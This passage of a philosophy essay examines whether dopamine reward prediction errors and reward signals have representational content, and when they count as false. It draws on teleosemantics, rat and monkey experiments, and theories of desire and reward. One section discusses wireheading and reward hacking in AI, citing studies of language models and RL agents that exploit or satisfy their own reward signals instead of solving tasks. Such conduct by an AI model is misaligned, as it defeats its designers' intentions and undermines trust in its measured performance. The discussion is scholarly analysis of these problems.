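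Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that statistics alone can't separate such readings. They discuss theories that say, roughly, that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. Such theories can't distinguish a state that represents another representation from one that represents an external stimulus but regularly has another representation among its causes. If they are right, we can't settle the question just by recording more dopamine neurons, and we also have to ask what the signal is for.

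The first press of a new lever also separates the two readings. There are no earlier presses to compare it with, but the brain may still start with an estimate, perhaps based on other levers. Forgetting separates them too. Suppose a lever has always delivered 0.9 units of reward, but the rat's estimate has faded to 0.4. If the next press delivers 0.9, the difference from past presses is zero, and a signal of zero would leave the faded estimate uncorrected. The difference from the current estimate is 0.5, and a signal of 0.5 would begin to correct it. The consumer needs the difference between the reward and the animal's current estimate, even if that estimate no longer reflects the animal's experience.

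Another deflationary reading treats the estimate as a physical quantity, such as the strength of a connection between neurons. The mechanism compares that strength with an incoming signal, and the comparison doesn't require either to be about anything. This is a reasonable description of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the comparison leads to better choices. To explain that, we have to mention that different strengths correspond to different amounts of food, which makes the estimate's content part of the explanation. A sceptic who doubted that such explanations require content in the frog will doubt it here too.

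Shea also discusses Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on feelings such as uncertainty, which seem to be about one's own thinking. Proust (2019) argues that animals can monitor how well their own cognition is going without representing their mental states as mental states. Shea can accept this, since a dopamine neuron doesn't represent an estimate *as* an estimate. His test is only whether the signal's correctness depends on what the estimate represents. Anyone who reserves the word "metarepresentation" for creatures with a concept of belief will reject his conclusion, but may still accept his account of the signal.

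A purely directive reading, which treats the signal only as a command, describes what the consumer does but leaves out why doing it has helped animals learn. The command can't be "raise the estimate by 0.06", because an error of 0.60 produces that change only when the learning rate is 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, the same signal raises the estimate by 0.30. The command would have to be "raise the estimate in proportion to 0.60", and 0.60 is the right number because the reward exceeded the estimate by that much. If the signal has the wrong size, the consumer can carry out the command perfectly and still make the estimate worse.

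### Figdor's alternative

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, agrees that prediction errors are about something but calls them evaluations rather than representations. A belief is supposed to match the world, but in her view an error signal isn't supposed to match anything, because its function is to encode a mismatch between two other things. Treating it as a representation seems to require discrepancies as a strange new kind of object for it to represent. She also thinks evaluations go wrong differently from beliefs. A belief is ordinarily just true or false, whereas an error signal is "optimistic" if it understates the actual error and "pessimistic" if it exaggerates it.

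These differences seem too small to support a new category. The sentence "Ann is six centimetres taller than Bill" represents a difference without implying that some strange object exists. A thermometer reading can also be too high or too low, by varying amounts. Figdor herself says that an error signal is mistaken when the difference it encodes isn't the actual one, so the signal already has the condition of correctness that Shea's test requires.

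Her theory is more helpful in explaining why a brain would send differences at all. Sending signals uses energy, and a receiver that already stores 0.40 needs only the further 0.60 to calculate that the reward was 1. When the prediction was right, the receiver needs no further information. This fits the behavior of the monkeys' neurons, which kept firing at their background rate when the expected juice arrived.

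### Prediction errors in general

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. It does this with a hierarchy of models, each of which sends predictions to the one below it and receives an error signal when they fail. In their example, someone wakes at night and thinks they see a sinister figure in the corner. When the person turns on the light, the input no longer fits that hypothesis, and the errors continue until the brain settles on a better one, a pile of clothes on a chair.

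In their sender and receiver diagram, the lower model sends the error signal and the higher model receives it. The receiver's function is to keep errors small over the long run, and doing so makes it more accurate about the world. The higher model's revisions in response to the signal help only if the signal correctly indicates how far off the prediction was. So the signal's descriptive content is that the prediction was wrong by a certain amount, which makes the signal a metarepresentation by Shea's test.

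In Shea's model, the error concerns a single stored number, the expected reward. In predictive processing, the higher model may represent a complicated network of causes. The error concerns one prediction from that model and doesn't indicate which part of the model was wrong. Neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain, but Pain and Mann don't regard it as settled that the brain contains the hierarchies predictive processing describes. Their claim is conditional on the theory being right.

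Action complicates the extension. According to predictive processing, a rat presses a lever by first predicting what pressing it will feel like. The prediction is false, since the lever is still up, and the rat removes the error by moving its paw. Pain and Mann accept that the prediction misrepresents the lever until the rat has pressed it. But the prediction also works like a goal, and a goal isn't mistaken just because it hasn't been achieved yet. The error signal could then mean that the goal hasn't been reached, instead of that the prediction was wrong. Shea's case avoids this problem because the consumer of a reward prediction error revises the estimate.

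### Errors about things that have no value

Shea's account assumes that the dopamine signal concerns reward. An important test is whether dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in 14 male rats during a three-phase task. They recorded from the nucleus accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum, both parts of the striatum, which receives many of the dopamine neurons' signals.

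- In the first phase the rats heard sounds in pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any food.
- In the second phase food pellets followed B, while nothing followed D.
- In the third phase the experimenters presented the sounds again and measured how long the rats spent at the food port during each.

The first phase is the crucial test of whether dopamine reflects only reward. If it does, A and B should cause the same amount of dopamine, because neither has led to reward. At first all four sounds caused similar peaks of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and these shrank as the sounds became familiar. But over 12 trials the peaks for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The same difference appeared in the dorsomedial striatum.

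Familiarity can't explain this, since the rats heard all four sounds equally often. Costa and colleagues trained five more rats and then reversed the order of the sounds in each pair. When B and D came first, and were therefore unexpected, the dopamine response to them returned. With another six rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Both sounds were familiar and each still followed another sound, but the response rose again, this time over several seconds. The rats had evidently learned which sound followed which, and dopamine reflected violations of those expectations.

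In the second phase, the same recording sites showed the usual reward prediction error, as the response to the pellets fell with training and the response to B grew. In the third phase, six rats with a normally working orbitofrontal cortex spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although food had never followed A. They had apparently combined what they learned in the first two phases. Of these six, the rats whose dopamine response to the predictable sounds had fallen most in the first phase later distinguished best between A and C. This is only a correlation in six animals, but earlier experiments that used light to switch dopamine neurons on and off had shown that their activity affects this kind of learning.

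A defender of the reward interpretation could say that the sounds had some value. New sounds might be worth hearing because they carry information, or the rats might have come to expect that sounds in general lead to food. Costa and colleagues reply that sounds trained in this way don't act as rewards in other experiments. They add that if A and C had been valuable in themselves, the response to them should have grown in the first phase, as the response to B did in the second, but it shrank. This second reply counts against the idea that the sounds were like food, but less against the idea that novelty is rewarding, because novelty wears off. But if "reward" includes any surprise that an animal might learn from, the claim that dopamine signals errors about reward no longer excludes much.

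Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, keeps the reward interpretation and adds beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. This can explain why dopamine neurons might respond to a sound like A after B has become a sign of food, since the animal can then infer that A has value. It less easily explains the first phase, when there was no food from which to infer value. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman instead propose that dopamine signals errors in both sensory and reward predictions. This hardly changes the learning rule, since V becomes a prediction of sound B if r stands for the occurrence of B instead of a reward.

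If they are right, Shea's conclusion that the signal is about a prediction still holds, but his description of the prediction is too narrow. The disjunction problem also returns. The same rise in dopamine can follow an unexpected pellet or an unexpected sound, so the content might be "more reward than predicted, or a sound that was not predicted". A more general content, such as "a current prediction was wrong", would avoid the "or" but would no longer specify which way the consumer should correct its estimate. Rewards can be better or worse than expected, so errors about them have a sign. "Revise the estimate upwards" is a sensible response to a surprisingly large reward, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a surprising tone. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* contrasts these signed errors with unsigned ones, which reflect only surprise, and reports that the two have at least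 partly separate bases in the brain.

### One signal or many?

The problem is easier to solve if the dopamine system sends several signals. The original theory assumed that all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number. Later recordings in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, showed that in complex surroundings different neurons respond to different features, such as the animal's position, but that they respond more alike when a reward arrives.

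One explanation is that each neuron signals an error for a different part of the value estimate. Suppose a rat expects 0.40 units of reward, 0.30 because of a tone and 0.10 because of its location, and receives 1 unit. If the brain credits half of the reward to each source, the error is 0.20 for the tone and 0.40 for the location. These add up to 0.60, the error a single signal would have carried. On this explanation, the signals are still about reward, but each has a narrower content. There would be no single dopamine signal whose content we could ask about, just as there is no single visual signal.

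Costa and colleagues say that models of this kind can't account for the first phase of the rat experiment, because the errors in these models still concern things with value. Separate signals might carry the other errors. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) distinguished two error signals in the human brain, one for unexpected rewards and one for unexpected changes of situation. If each had its own consumer, each could have a definite content. In the rats, however, errors about sounds and about food appeared at the same recording sites. The measurements combined dopamine from many nerve endings, so they can't show whether the two kinds of error came from the same neurons. But Costa and colleagues cite other work in which individual neurons that signalled reward errors also responded to unexpected changes in what the reward was like.

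Millikan's theory could also divide the content by consumer, since different mechanisms may use the same release of dopamine. If one uses it to adjust the value of a lever and another uses it to learn which sound follows which, the release could mean "more reward than predicted" for the first and "this sound was not predicted" for the second. The first content would then be false whenever a worthless sound triggered the release. Whether this happens often enough to be a problem depends on how the two mechanisms respond, which recordings of dopamine release alone don't show.

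### Do brains represent value?

All this assumes that there is a value estimate for the error to be about. Economists can describe an animal's choices with a single scale of value if the choices are consistent enough. But as *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* points out, this doesn't show that the brain consults a representation of value when it chooses. The post quotes the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, who argue that a brain has to combine attributes as different as colour, taste and health benefits into one value to compare any two options. According to the post, the brain is unlikely to keep a complete list of values, with separate entries for one beer, two beers and three, and more likely works out many of them when it needs them.

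The third phase of the rat experiment supports this. Food had never followed A, so the rats had not learned a value for it directly from experience. When the experimenters suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of eight rats, they no longer preferred the food port more during A than during C, but they still preferred it more during B than during D. They seem to have kept a value learned from experience but lost the ability to infer one. Shea's argument can cover both cases if the inferred value is also a representation. But correcting an inferred value may mean changing the animal's beliefs about what follows what, rather than revising a single stored number.

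A more radical doubt is whether the brain makes value estimates at all. Perhaps rewards only strengthen whatever action came before them, so that a rat acquires a tendency to press a lever without representing the reward that pressing it brings. The monkey recordings are difficult to explain this way. The monkeys didn't have to do anything to get the juice, so there was no action to strengthen, yet their neurons reacted when the juice failed to arrive, which means something in their brains had predicted it.

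But the monkeys could predict juice without representing its value. The dip would also occur if they had expected only a sweet taste at a certain moment, and the rat study suggests that dopamine also responds to failed sensory predictions. To show that the monkeys predicted value, experimenters would have to show that the brain treats different rewards, such as a little juice and a larger amount of water, as interchangeable when the animal values them equally. If the monkeys predicted only the taste, the error signal would still be about another representation, as Shea claims, but not one of value. Shea's claim would be false if the brain had only tendencies to act and no predictions, because the signal would then have no representation to be about.

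## 2004 to 2026: what would make a reward signal false

Shea's account explains how a reward prediction error can be wrong, but it takes r, the brain's registration of the reward, for granted. Suppose a rat's estimate for a drink is 0.40, and its brain registers a reward of 1 although the drink does the rat no good. An error signal of 0.60 is then correct, since r exceeded the estimate by 0.60, yet the rat learns to prefer a useless drink. The mistake seems to be in r, but r can be mistaken only if it represents something.

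In a computer program, the learner receives r as a number from outside. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, finds this unproblematic because the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the program should achieve. Animals have no such designer. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple is a sensory observation, and nothing in nature awards points for it as a video game does, so the animal has to infer the reward from what it senses. One system in the brain therefore produces r in response to stimuli, and another uses r to revise value estimates. Neander's theory applies to the first system and Millikan's to the second.

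### Sugar, sweetener, drug and electrode

The conclusions in this comparison come from applying the two theories to reward, not from what Millikan or Neander wrote about these cases. A simple case is an animal whose brain sets the reward signal r to 1 whenever something tastes sweet.

On Millikan's theory, the consumer of r is the mechanism that revises value estimates, and its function is to make the animal repeat useful actions. Learning from r helped the animal's ancestors when the sweet thing supplied energy, so r means roughly "that brought energy". On Neander's theory, r represents the feature of sugar that the system was selected to respond to. That feature is sweetness, because the energy in sugar has no effect on the tongue, just as a worm's food value has no effect on a toad's eyes. So r means roughly "something sweet is in the mouth".

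| What causes r | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | true | true |
| A sweetener without calories | false | true |
| A drug acting directly on dopamine cells | false | false |
| An electrode | false | false |

The theories give different results only for the sweetener, which resembles the cardboard stripe that the toad treats as a worm. Neander's result is not quite certain, because it depends on which property of sugar caused the response in ancestral animals. If it was the ability to activate sweet receptors, the sweetener has that property too, so r is not false. If selection favoured the tongue for responding to sugar in particular, the sweetener is more like the grey patch that looks reddish, and r is false.

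Real animals have more than one source of information about sugar. According to the blog post *Pleasure and Desire*, the gut sends unconscious reward signals for sugar and fat to structures beneath the cortex. A sweetener presumably activates the tongue without producing the gut's signal. Since the gut responds to the nutrients themselves, Neander and Millikan would assign its signal nearly the same content. They therefore disagree most when an animal detects a benefit by an outward sign, such as sweetness.

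A brain that uses a single r for everything rewarding creates a problem for both theories. Sugar, water and warmth would all produce r, so on Neander's theory it might mean "something sweet, or water, or warmth", which is the disjunction problem again. She could avoid this by applying her theory only to the separate sensory signals that feed into r, since she restricts it to perception anyway. Millikan has to find a benefit that all three share, and the obvious candidate is that they contribute to survival and reproduction. But then r would be false whenever someone who already eats too much enjoys a spoonful of sugar. This content is too demanding, as it was in Hall's example of the infected fly.

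*What is to be Done?* (Spurrett 2012) emphasizes that dopamine neurons encode aspects of the error, not the reward itself. If the drug or the electrode acts directly on these neurons, it may therefore change the error signal without changing r. On Shea's account, the error signal is then false because no reward exceeded the estimate.

What the animal learns depends on how the drug changes the error. Suppose the drug itself brings no reward, so r is 0, and the estimate V starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

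- If the drug adds 1 to whatever the error would have been, the error is 1 − V. The estimate rises towards 1 and levels off, exactly as it would if r were 1.
- If the drug produces an error of 1 however high the estimate already is, the estimate rises by 0.1 with every dose. It reaches 2 after 20 doses and keeps rising.

When the drug only adds to the error, we can't tell from the course of learning whether r or the error signal was false. When the drug holds the error constant, the estimate eventually exceeds any reward the drug brings. Something like this may happen in addiction. Pober (2024) reports in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. He relies on findings by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, but acknowledges that they interpret these findings differently and don't think the brain structures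 involved calculate expected and received reward.

An artificial signal can have the same effects as a natural one. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes an experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) in which rats heard a tone and then received electrical stimulation of the midbrain regions that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized to process that tone better, and blocking the dopamine receptors in that cortex prevented the change. The mechanisms that use the signal apparently worked normally, but the signal they received was faulty because the tone had led to nothing useful to the rats.

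### Could reward be only a command?

Perhaps r has only directive content, such as "more of this". A command can go unfulfilled but can't be false, so on this view none of the four cases involves a false reward signal. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward defend a theory of this kind about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, arguing that an experience is pleasant because it commands more of itself. Their theory is about how experiences feel, and r may be unconscious, so applying the theory to r would need further argument.

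If r is a command to do more of the action that came before it, a rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation and then presses again has obeyed. The rat also obeys, and very effectively, if r is a command to get more r. A supporter of this view can say that the electrode is bad for the rat, but not that it misleads the rat's brain.

The size of r is a problem for this view, just as the size of the error signal was for a purely directive reading of it. Suppose one berry patch supplies twice as much energy as another, but r is 1 for the richer patch and 2 for the poorer one. An animal that follows both commands exactly will prefer the poorer patch. To explain why learning from r usually helps animals, we have to mention that larger values of r have tended to go with larger benefits. This suggests that r is descriptive as well as directive, like the hen's food call.

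Someone who thinks reward signals are commands can answer that an order may suit the circumstances without describing them. For example, a general's order to advance may be wise because the enemy is weak, but it isn't a report that the enemy is weak. This is a good answer for a signal that is either on or off, but it is less convincing for r, because the learning rule subtracts the value estimate from r. If the estimate represents an amount of reward, the subtraction makes sense only if r stands for an amount of the same thing.

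### Schroeder's theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) bases a theory of desire on reward. The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. Millikan's and Papineau's accounts fall under action, because they explain desires by the results that desires have the function of producing. Schroeder thinks that action and pleasure are only typical effects of desire, and that a state is a desire because of its connection with reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes the theory as the view that to desire something is to use representations of it "to drive reward-based learning".

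Pober illustrates this with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain represents the smile and releases a positive learning signal as a result, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval. The desire is the lasting connection between the representation and the signal. Pober compares it to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch when the light is off. Juan can therefore have the desire while asleep.

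One argument for the theory is that desire's other two connections, to action and to pleasure, can be missing. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. He has a disposition to act, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that can't move but feel hope and despair about the weather, and they do seem to have desires. Tan argues against defining desire by pleasure, citing a 1991 study in which heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a small dose of morphine, even though they rated the dose as worthless. They wouldn't do the same for salt water.

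Schroeder was a student of Dretske, who had suggested in 1988 that desires determine what will drive this kind of learning. Like Dretske, he extends representation beyond perception and belief. He holds that pleasure represents an increase in the satisfaction of a person's desires, relative to what they expected. Pleasure can therefore be false. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats enjoying a memory or a fantasy as misrepresentation. The same reasoning implies that pleasure from a drug or an electrode is false if nothing the person wants has happened.

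The theory doesn't set a similar standard for r. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder wrote in 2014 that to desire something is to "constitute" it as a reward. If Juan's brain makes the smile a reward by responding to it in this way, his brain can't be wrong that the smile is a reward. It can be wrong about whether she smiled, which is an ordinary error of perception.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether Schroeder's theory fits either desire or the brain. On his account, a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping blood sugar and other quantities at their proper levels, which seems an odd description of the desire. The review also points out that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain. If pleasure gets its content from the dopamine signal,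 it is doubtful that this content is an increase in satisfied desire.

Pober agrees that desires belong to the reward system but identifies them with its predictions. His example is Marge, who finds the thought of eating frog legs disgusting, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Her reward system was presumably ready to respond to the taste all along, so Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she already wanted frog legs. On Pober's theory she didn't, because her reward system didn't predict that she would find them rewarding. His version also allows a desire to be mistaken, since a prediction can be too high or too low. But these are predictions of r, so they can't show whether r itself is accurate.

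### The puzzle of reward

At a symposium in May 2026, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that philosophers and scientists expect reward to do two incompatible jobs. As *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the puzzle, reward must be simple enough for inborn signals to provide it, so that it can teach, and must also be what an agent ultimately tries to obtain. Inborn signals can respond to calories and injuries, but people also pursue truth, fairness and their children's well-being, and it is hard to see how a simple inborn signal could register these.

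The view De Font-Reaulx calls nativism identifies reward with the inborn signals that food, sex and bodily harm produce. Other things, such as a 20-dollar bill, become valuable because they lead to these signals. Nativism fits the learning rule well, but it makes science and love mere means of producing inborn signals. It also implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces r. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard such behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as pathological, and that people can resist it when they reflect.

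A nativist can reply that an animal doesn't have to aim at the signal that trains it. A rat that has learned to value cheese looks for cheese, and may never look for a way to produce r directly. But if the rat happens to press a button that produces a larger r, the learning rule will give the button a higher value than the cheese. Nativism explains this preference but gives no reason to call it a mistake.

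On the goal-based view, reward consists in achieving what one wants for its own sake, including acquired goals. Juechems and Summerfield developed a version of this view from theories of how the body regulates itself. They suggest that the brain represents its current state and a desired state, or setpoint, for each of several needs. An action's reward is how much it reduces the distance between the two.

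Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If distance works as it does on a map, the animal is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its setpoint. One unit of water would reduce this distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, so its reward is about 0.76. One unit of food would instead reduce it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, so its reward is about 0.53. Further water would bring less reward, and drinking past the setpoint would bring a negative reward. Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

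Their model suggests another content for r, "my needs have decreased by this much". This content covers food and water without an "or", and it doesn't mention reproduction. If a sweetener made the brain register less hunger without reducing the animal's needs, r would be false. The model also explains why the correct r for the same drink can be large on one occasion and small on another.

De Font-Reaulx has two objections to the goal-based view. One is that people seem to acquire goals by learning, but learning already needs something to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide. The other is that proving a mathematical conjecture and getting enough calories play such different roles in a person's life that it is doubtful both are reward in the same sense. Juechems and Summerfield can answer the first objection by starting with inborn setpoints for hunger and fatigue, but they would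 still have to explain how someone gets from these to a setpoint for moral worth.

De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, separates the two jobs. The inborn signals teach by providing evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. The mind tries to estimate basic value and aims for it. He compares r to the retinal signals that the brain uses to judge how far away an object is. Those signals change the brain's representation of distance, but the representation is about the object's distance, not about the signals.

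In his formal model, an unknown quantity θ determines the basic value of each outcome. The agent never observes θ directly, so it starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as reward signals and other evidence arrive. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite, because the label is also evidence about θ.

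On this model, an agent could discount an artificial signal. Suppose someone thinks an activity is equally likely to have basic value or to have none. If valuable activities produce a strong reward signal 90 per cent of the time and worthless ones 10 per cent of the time, a strong signal raises the probability that this activity is valuable from 50 to 90 per cent. But if the person knows that an electrode produced the signal and would have done so whether or not the activity was valuable, the probability stays at 50 per cent. De Font-Reaulx compares this to allowing for an optical illusion once we know its cause.

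One objection is that this is no longer reinforcement learning, since the agent doesn't maximize the signal. De Font-Reaulx replies that the standard theory is a special case of his, in which the agent learns from the same signal it tries to maximize. Another objection is that his theory seems to require real values in the world for minds to detect. He denies this and says that basic value is whatever has the role in the mind of regulating motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. The theory is therefore compatible with many views about value, but it leaves open whether any of Kurt's estimates could be accurate.

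### Noise and bias

Suppose the true value of an action is 1, and the reward signal after each performance is 0 or 2, equally often. Every signal is wrong by 1, but the errors are noise that a learner can average out over many trials. When the learner's estimate is 1, the errors of −1 and +1 cancel out over time, so the estimate fluctuates around the true value.

Now suppose that the signal is either 1 or 2, equally often, so that it averages 1.5. The estimate settles around 1.5, where the errors are −0.5 and +0.5. It is half a unit too high, a bias that more experience won't correct. The signals alone don't reveal the bias, because an action whose true value was 1.5 could produce the same sequence.

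If r means "this action is worth this much", then the animal in the noisy case learns the truth from signals that are all false, while half the signals in the biased case are exactly true and still lead the animal to learn something false. Learning therefore depends less on whether individual signals are true than on whether their errors tend to go in one direction. This complicates Millikan's method of finding content in the occasions on which a signal led to success, because the success of a value estimate depends on many signals together. The same difficulty arose with the beavers, because the spread of their diving depended on both true and false alarms.

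According to de Font-Reaulx, temporal-difference learning reaches the right values if the learner stores a separate estimate for each situation and the signal, averaged over its noise, equals the basic value of each step. It can fail to reach them if the signal is systematically misleading. In his example, basic value consists in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

Some biases in a reward signal do no harm. If two levers are worth 1 and 2 and both signals are 0.5 too high, an animal that only has to choose between them will still choose the better one. It will choose the worse one if only that lever's signal is too high, and by more than the difference in value between the levers. This is how an animal could come to prefer a sweetener to food.

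De Font-Reaulx connects his model with the corrupted reward channels that Everitt and colleagues described in 2017. A reward channel is corrupt if a learner's observed reward can differ from the true reward. Noise and bias both corrupt a channel, but bias is harder to deal with because the learner can't detect it from the observed rewards alone. The learner needs other evidence, such as the doughnut's label. If an animal's tongue responds to a drink but its gut doesn't, the animal has some evidence of this kind, unless both signals are biased in the same direction.

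### Stimulating one's own reward signal

Computer scientists call it "wireheading" when a system interferes with how its reward is measured. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from cases in which the reward function measures what its designer built it to measure, but that isn't what the designer wanted. Engineers can address the second problem by specifying the reward better, but preventing wireheading requires a system that can't control its own reward signal. Either problem can occur when a trained system exploits a score.

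The electrode is a clear case of wireheading, and r is false on both Millikan's theory and Neander's. The sweetener is harder to classify. On Neander's theory, r correctly represents sweetness, but sweetness no longer goes with energy, so the case resembles a badly chosen reward function. On Millikan's theory, r is false, although nobody has tampered with anything. Misrepresentation therefore doesn't require tampering, even if tampering usually leads to it.

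An agent won't necessarily stop producing a signal because it is false. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments in which programs received a reward for relieving simulated needs, up to a fixed limit. The programs were trained on two tasks with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In both, they ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more at every setting tested. A reward signal that the programs could satisfy by themselves was worse than no signal. A modest penalty for resetting the needs was enough to make the programs solve the task again.

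De Font-Reaulx says that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead, because that would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about its own target. This is plausible for an agent that reasons about where its signals come from. But he also notes that an agent can learn basic value by the ordinary temporal-difference rule, without any such reasoning, if its signals are unbiased. An agent that learns this way would learn to wirehead if it could, because the rule treats every signal alike. The ability to discount evidence protects an agent from wireheading, but an evidentialist account of what its signals mean doesn't guarantee that it has this ability.

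### What makes a value estimate accurate?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually count a value estimate as accurate if it equals the reward, r, that will actually follow. Aronowitz notes in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that such estimates provably converge on the best values in some cases. By this standard, a rat that assigns a high value to a stimulation button is right, since pressing it does produce r. The standard compares the estimate only with r, so it can't show that the estimate is wrong about anything else.

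If r is evidence of something else, the rat's estimate may be inaccurate even though it predicts r perfectly. De Font-Reaulx's model requires a true value of θ for the estimate to match, but he says it is a further question whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate. Teleosemantics could answer it. Selection favoured learning from r because r tended to go with some benefit, such as energy or a reduction in need, so a value estimate is accurate if it equals the amount of that benefit to come. By that standard, the rat's estimate for the button is far too high.

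This answer works best for food and water. It also seems to imply, strangely, that a mathematician overestimates the value of a proof that will never benefit anyone's body. A defender can reply that the estimate can be inaccurate in this sense without the mathematician having any reason to change it, because what people should care about doesn't follow from facts about selection. Or the defender can follow Dretske and Papineau in treating learning as a source of functions, so that the standard for a learned value comes from the person's own history. But then the rat's history with the button may give its signal a new function too, and it would no longer be clear that the rat's estimate is a mistake.

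Accuracy also depends on how an agent divides up its options. Aronowitz imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. Her estimates for meat and dairy may be perfectly accurate and still ignore differences that now matter more to her, such as whether the food is spicy. Similarly, suppose that half the sweet drinks an animal finds contain 1 unit of energy and the rest contain none. An estimate of 0.5 is accurate as an average for sweet drinks but wrong for every individual drink.

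For a program, the standard could more simply come from people's intentions, as it does for a fuel gauge, rather than from the functions of the program's own states. If the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the program should achieve, then r is false when it is high and the program hasn't achieved it.

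## 2011 to 2026: whether training gives internal states functions

People's intentions can set the standard for a program's reward, but nobody decides what each state inside a trained program is for. Training adjusts a huge number of connections until the program does well. If training is a kind of selection, the resulting states may have functions of their own. But natural selection works on things that reproduce, and neither a rat's habits nor a program's connections do.

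### Selection without offspring

Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that selection can create functions without reproduction. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he defines a trait's function as the effect that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a biological population. An item is differentially retained when it lasts longer than its rivals because of something it does.

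Garson's main example in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) is the competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. He describes experiments from the 1960s on kittens. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and they don't recover when the cover comes off. The open eye's synapses evidently drive out the others. Disuse alone can't explain the loss, because a kitten blinded in both eyes keeps its neurons that respond to both. A surviving synapse is there because it carried visual information, so its function is to carry that information.

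Philosophers accept the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that appealing to competition between synapses does the same, so he sees no reason to require copying for functions. Millikan could say that new arrangements of synapses have derived functions, which come from the brain's inherited ability to adapt. Garson thinks this gives similar results but is needlessly indirect. Fernando et al. (2012) call most theories of synaptic selection "selectionist but not truly Darwinian", because nothing in them copies itself. Garson can accept that, since his claim is about functions, not the definition of natural selection.

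One objection to Garson's theory is that it creates too many functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson answers that the rocks aren't a population, because one rock's survival doesn't depend on another's. Neander suggested a more difficult case, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replies that each member of a proper population affects many others, whereas a rock grinds only its neighbours. But this is a difference of degree, so it is unclear how much interaction a function requires.

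Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, still requires a population, which he defines as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, rejects the whole extension and defends Millikan's reproduction requirement.

The requirement also excludes some learning. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson says this strengthening alone creates no new function, because the connection hasn't competed with anything.

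### Reward as a signal and as a selector

In Pain and Mann's example, a rat that learns to press a lever for food acquires a disposition with its own function. Pain and Mann treat the rat's earlier presses as the ancestors of later ones. On Garson's view, the disposition can have a function without ancestors if it has outlasted other dispositions, such as running or jumping. The reward signal r, which the rat's brain produces when the food arrives, strengthens the disposition to press.

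In this process r determines which dispositions last, much as survival and reproduction determine which traits spread. It may also be a signal with content, such as "that brought energy". But if r strengthens whatever came before it, it will favour actions that produce r whether or not it represents anything.

This makes it harder to say what the rat's pressing is for. Garson says that the function of such behaviour is to produce the reward, such as a food pellet. But pressing produced a pellet, the pellet produced a taste, the taste produced r, and r strengthened the habit. As with Neander's antelope gene, every step contributed to the result. If a rat instead presses a lever to stimulate its own dopamine neurons through an electrode, without any food, it keeps the habit only because of the stimulation. On Garson's theory, that habit therefore has the function of producing stimulation.

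Garson says that neuroscientists wouldn't call self-stimulation a function of the brain region that contains those neurons. The two claims are compatible, because the region got its function from natural selection and the habit got its function from learning. Garson accepts that functions from different kinds of selection can conflict, and suggests drug addiction as a possible example.

However, r can't get its own content from the learning it drives. Suppose r represented whatever outcome the habits it strengthened had the function of producing. Once the rat had learned to use the electrode, stimulation would be part of what r represented, and r would be true whenever the electrode caused it. Anything that reliably produced r would soon become part of its content, which is the disjunction problem again. The standard for when r is true therefore has to come from outside that learning. Natural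 selection can supply it in a rat, but a program needs another source.

### Does training select?

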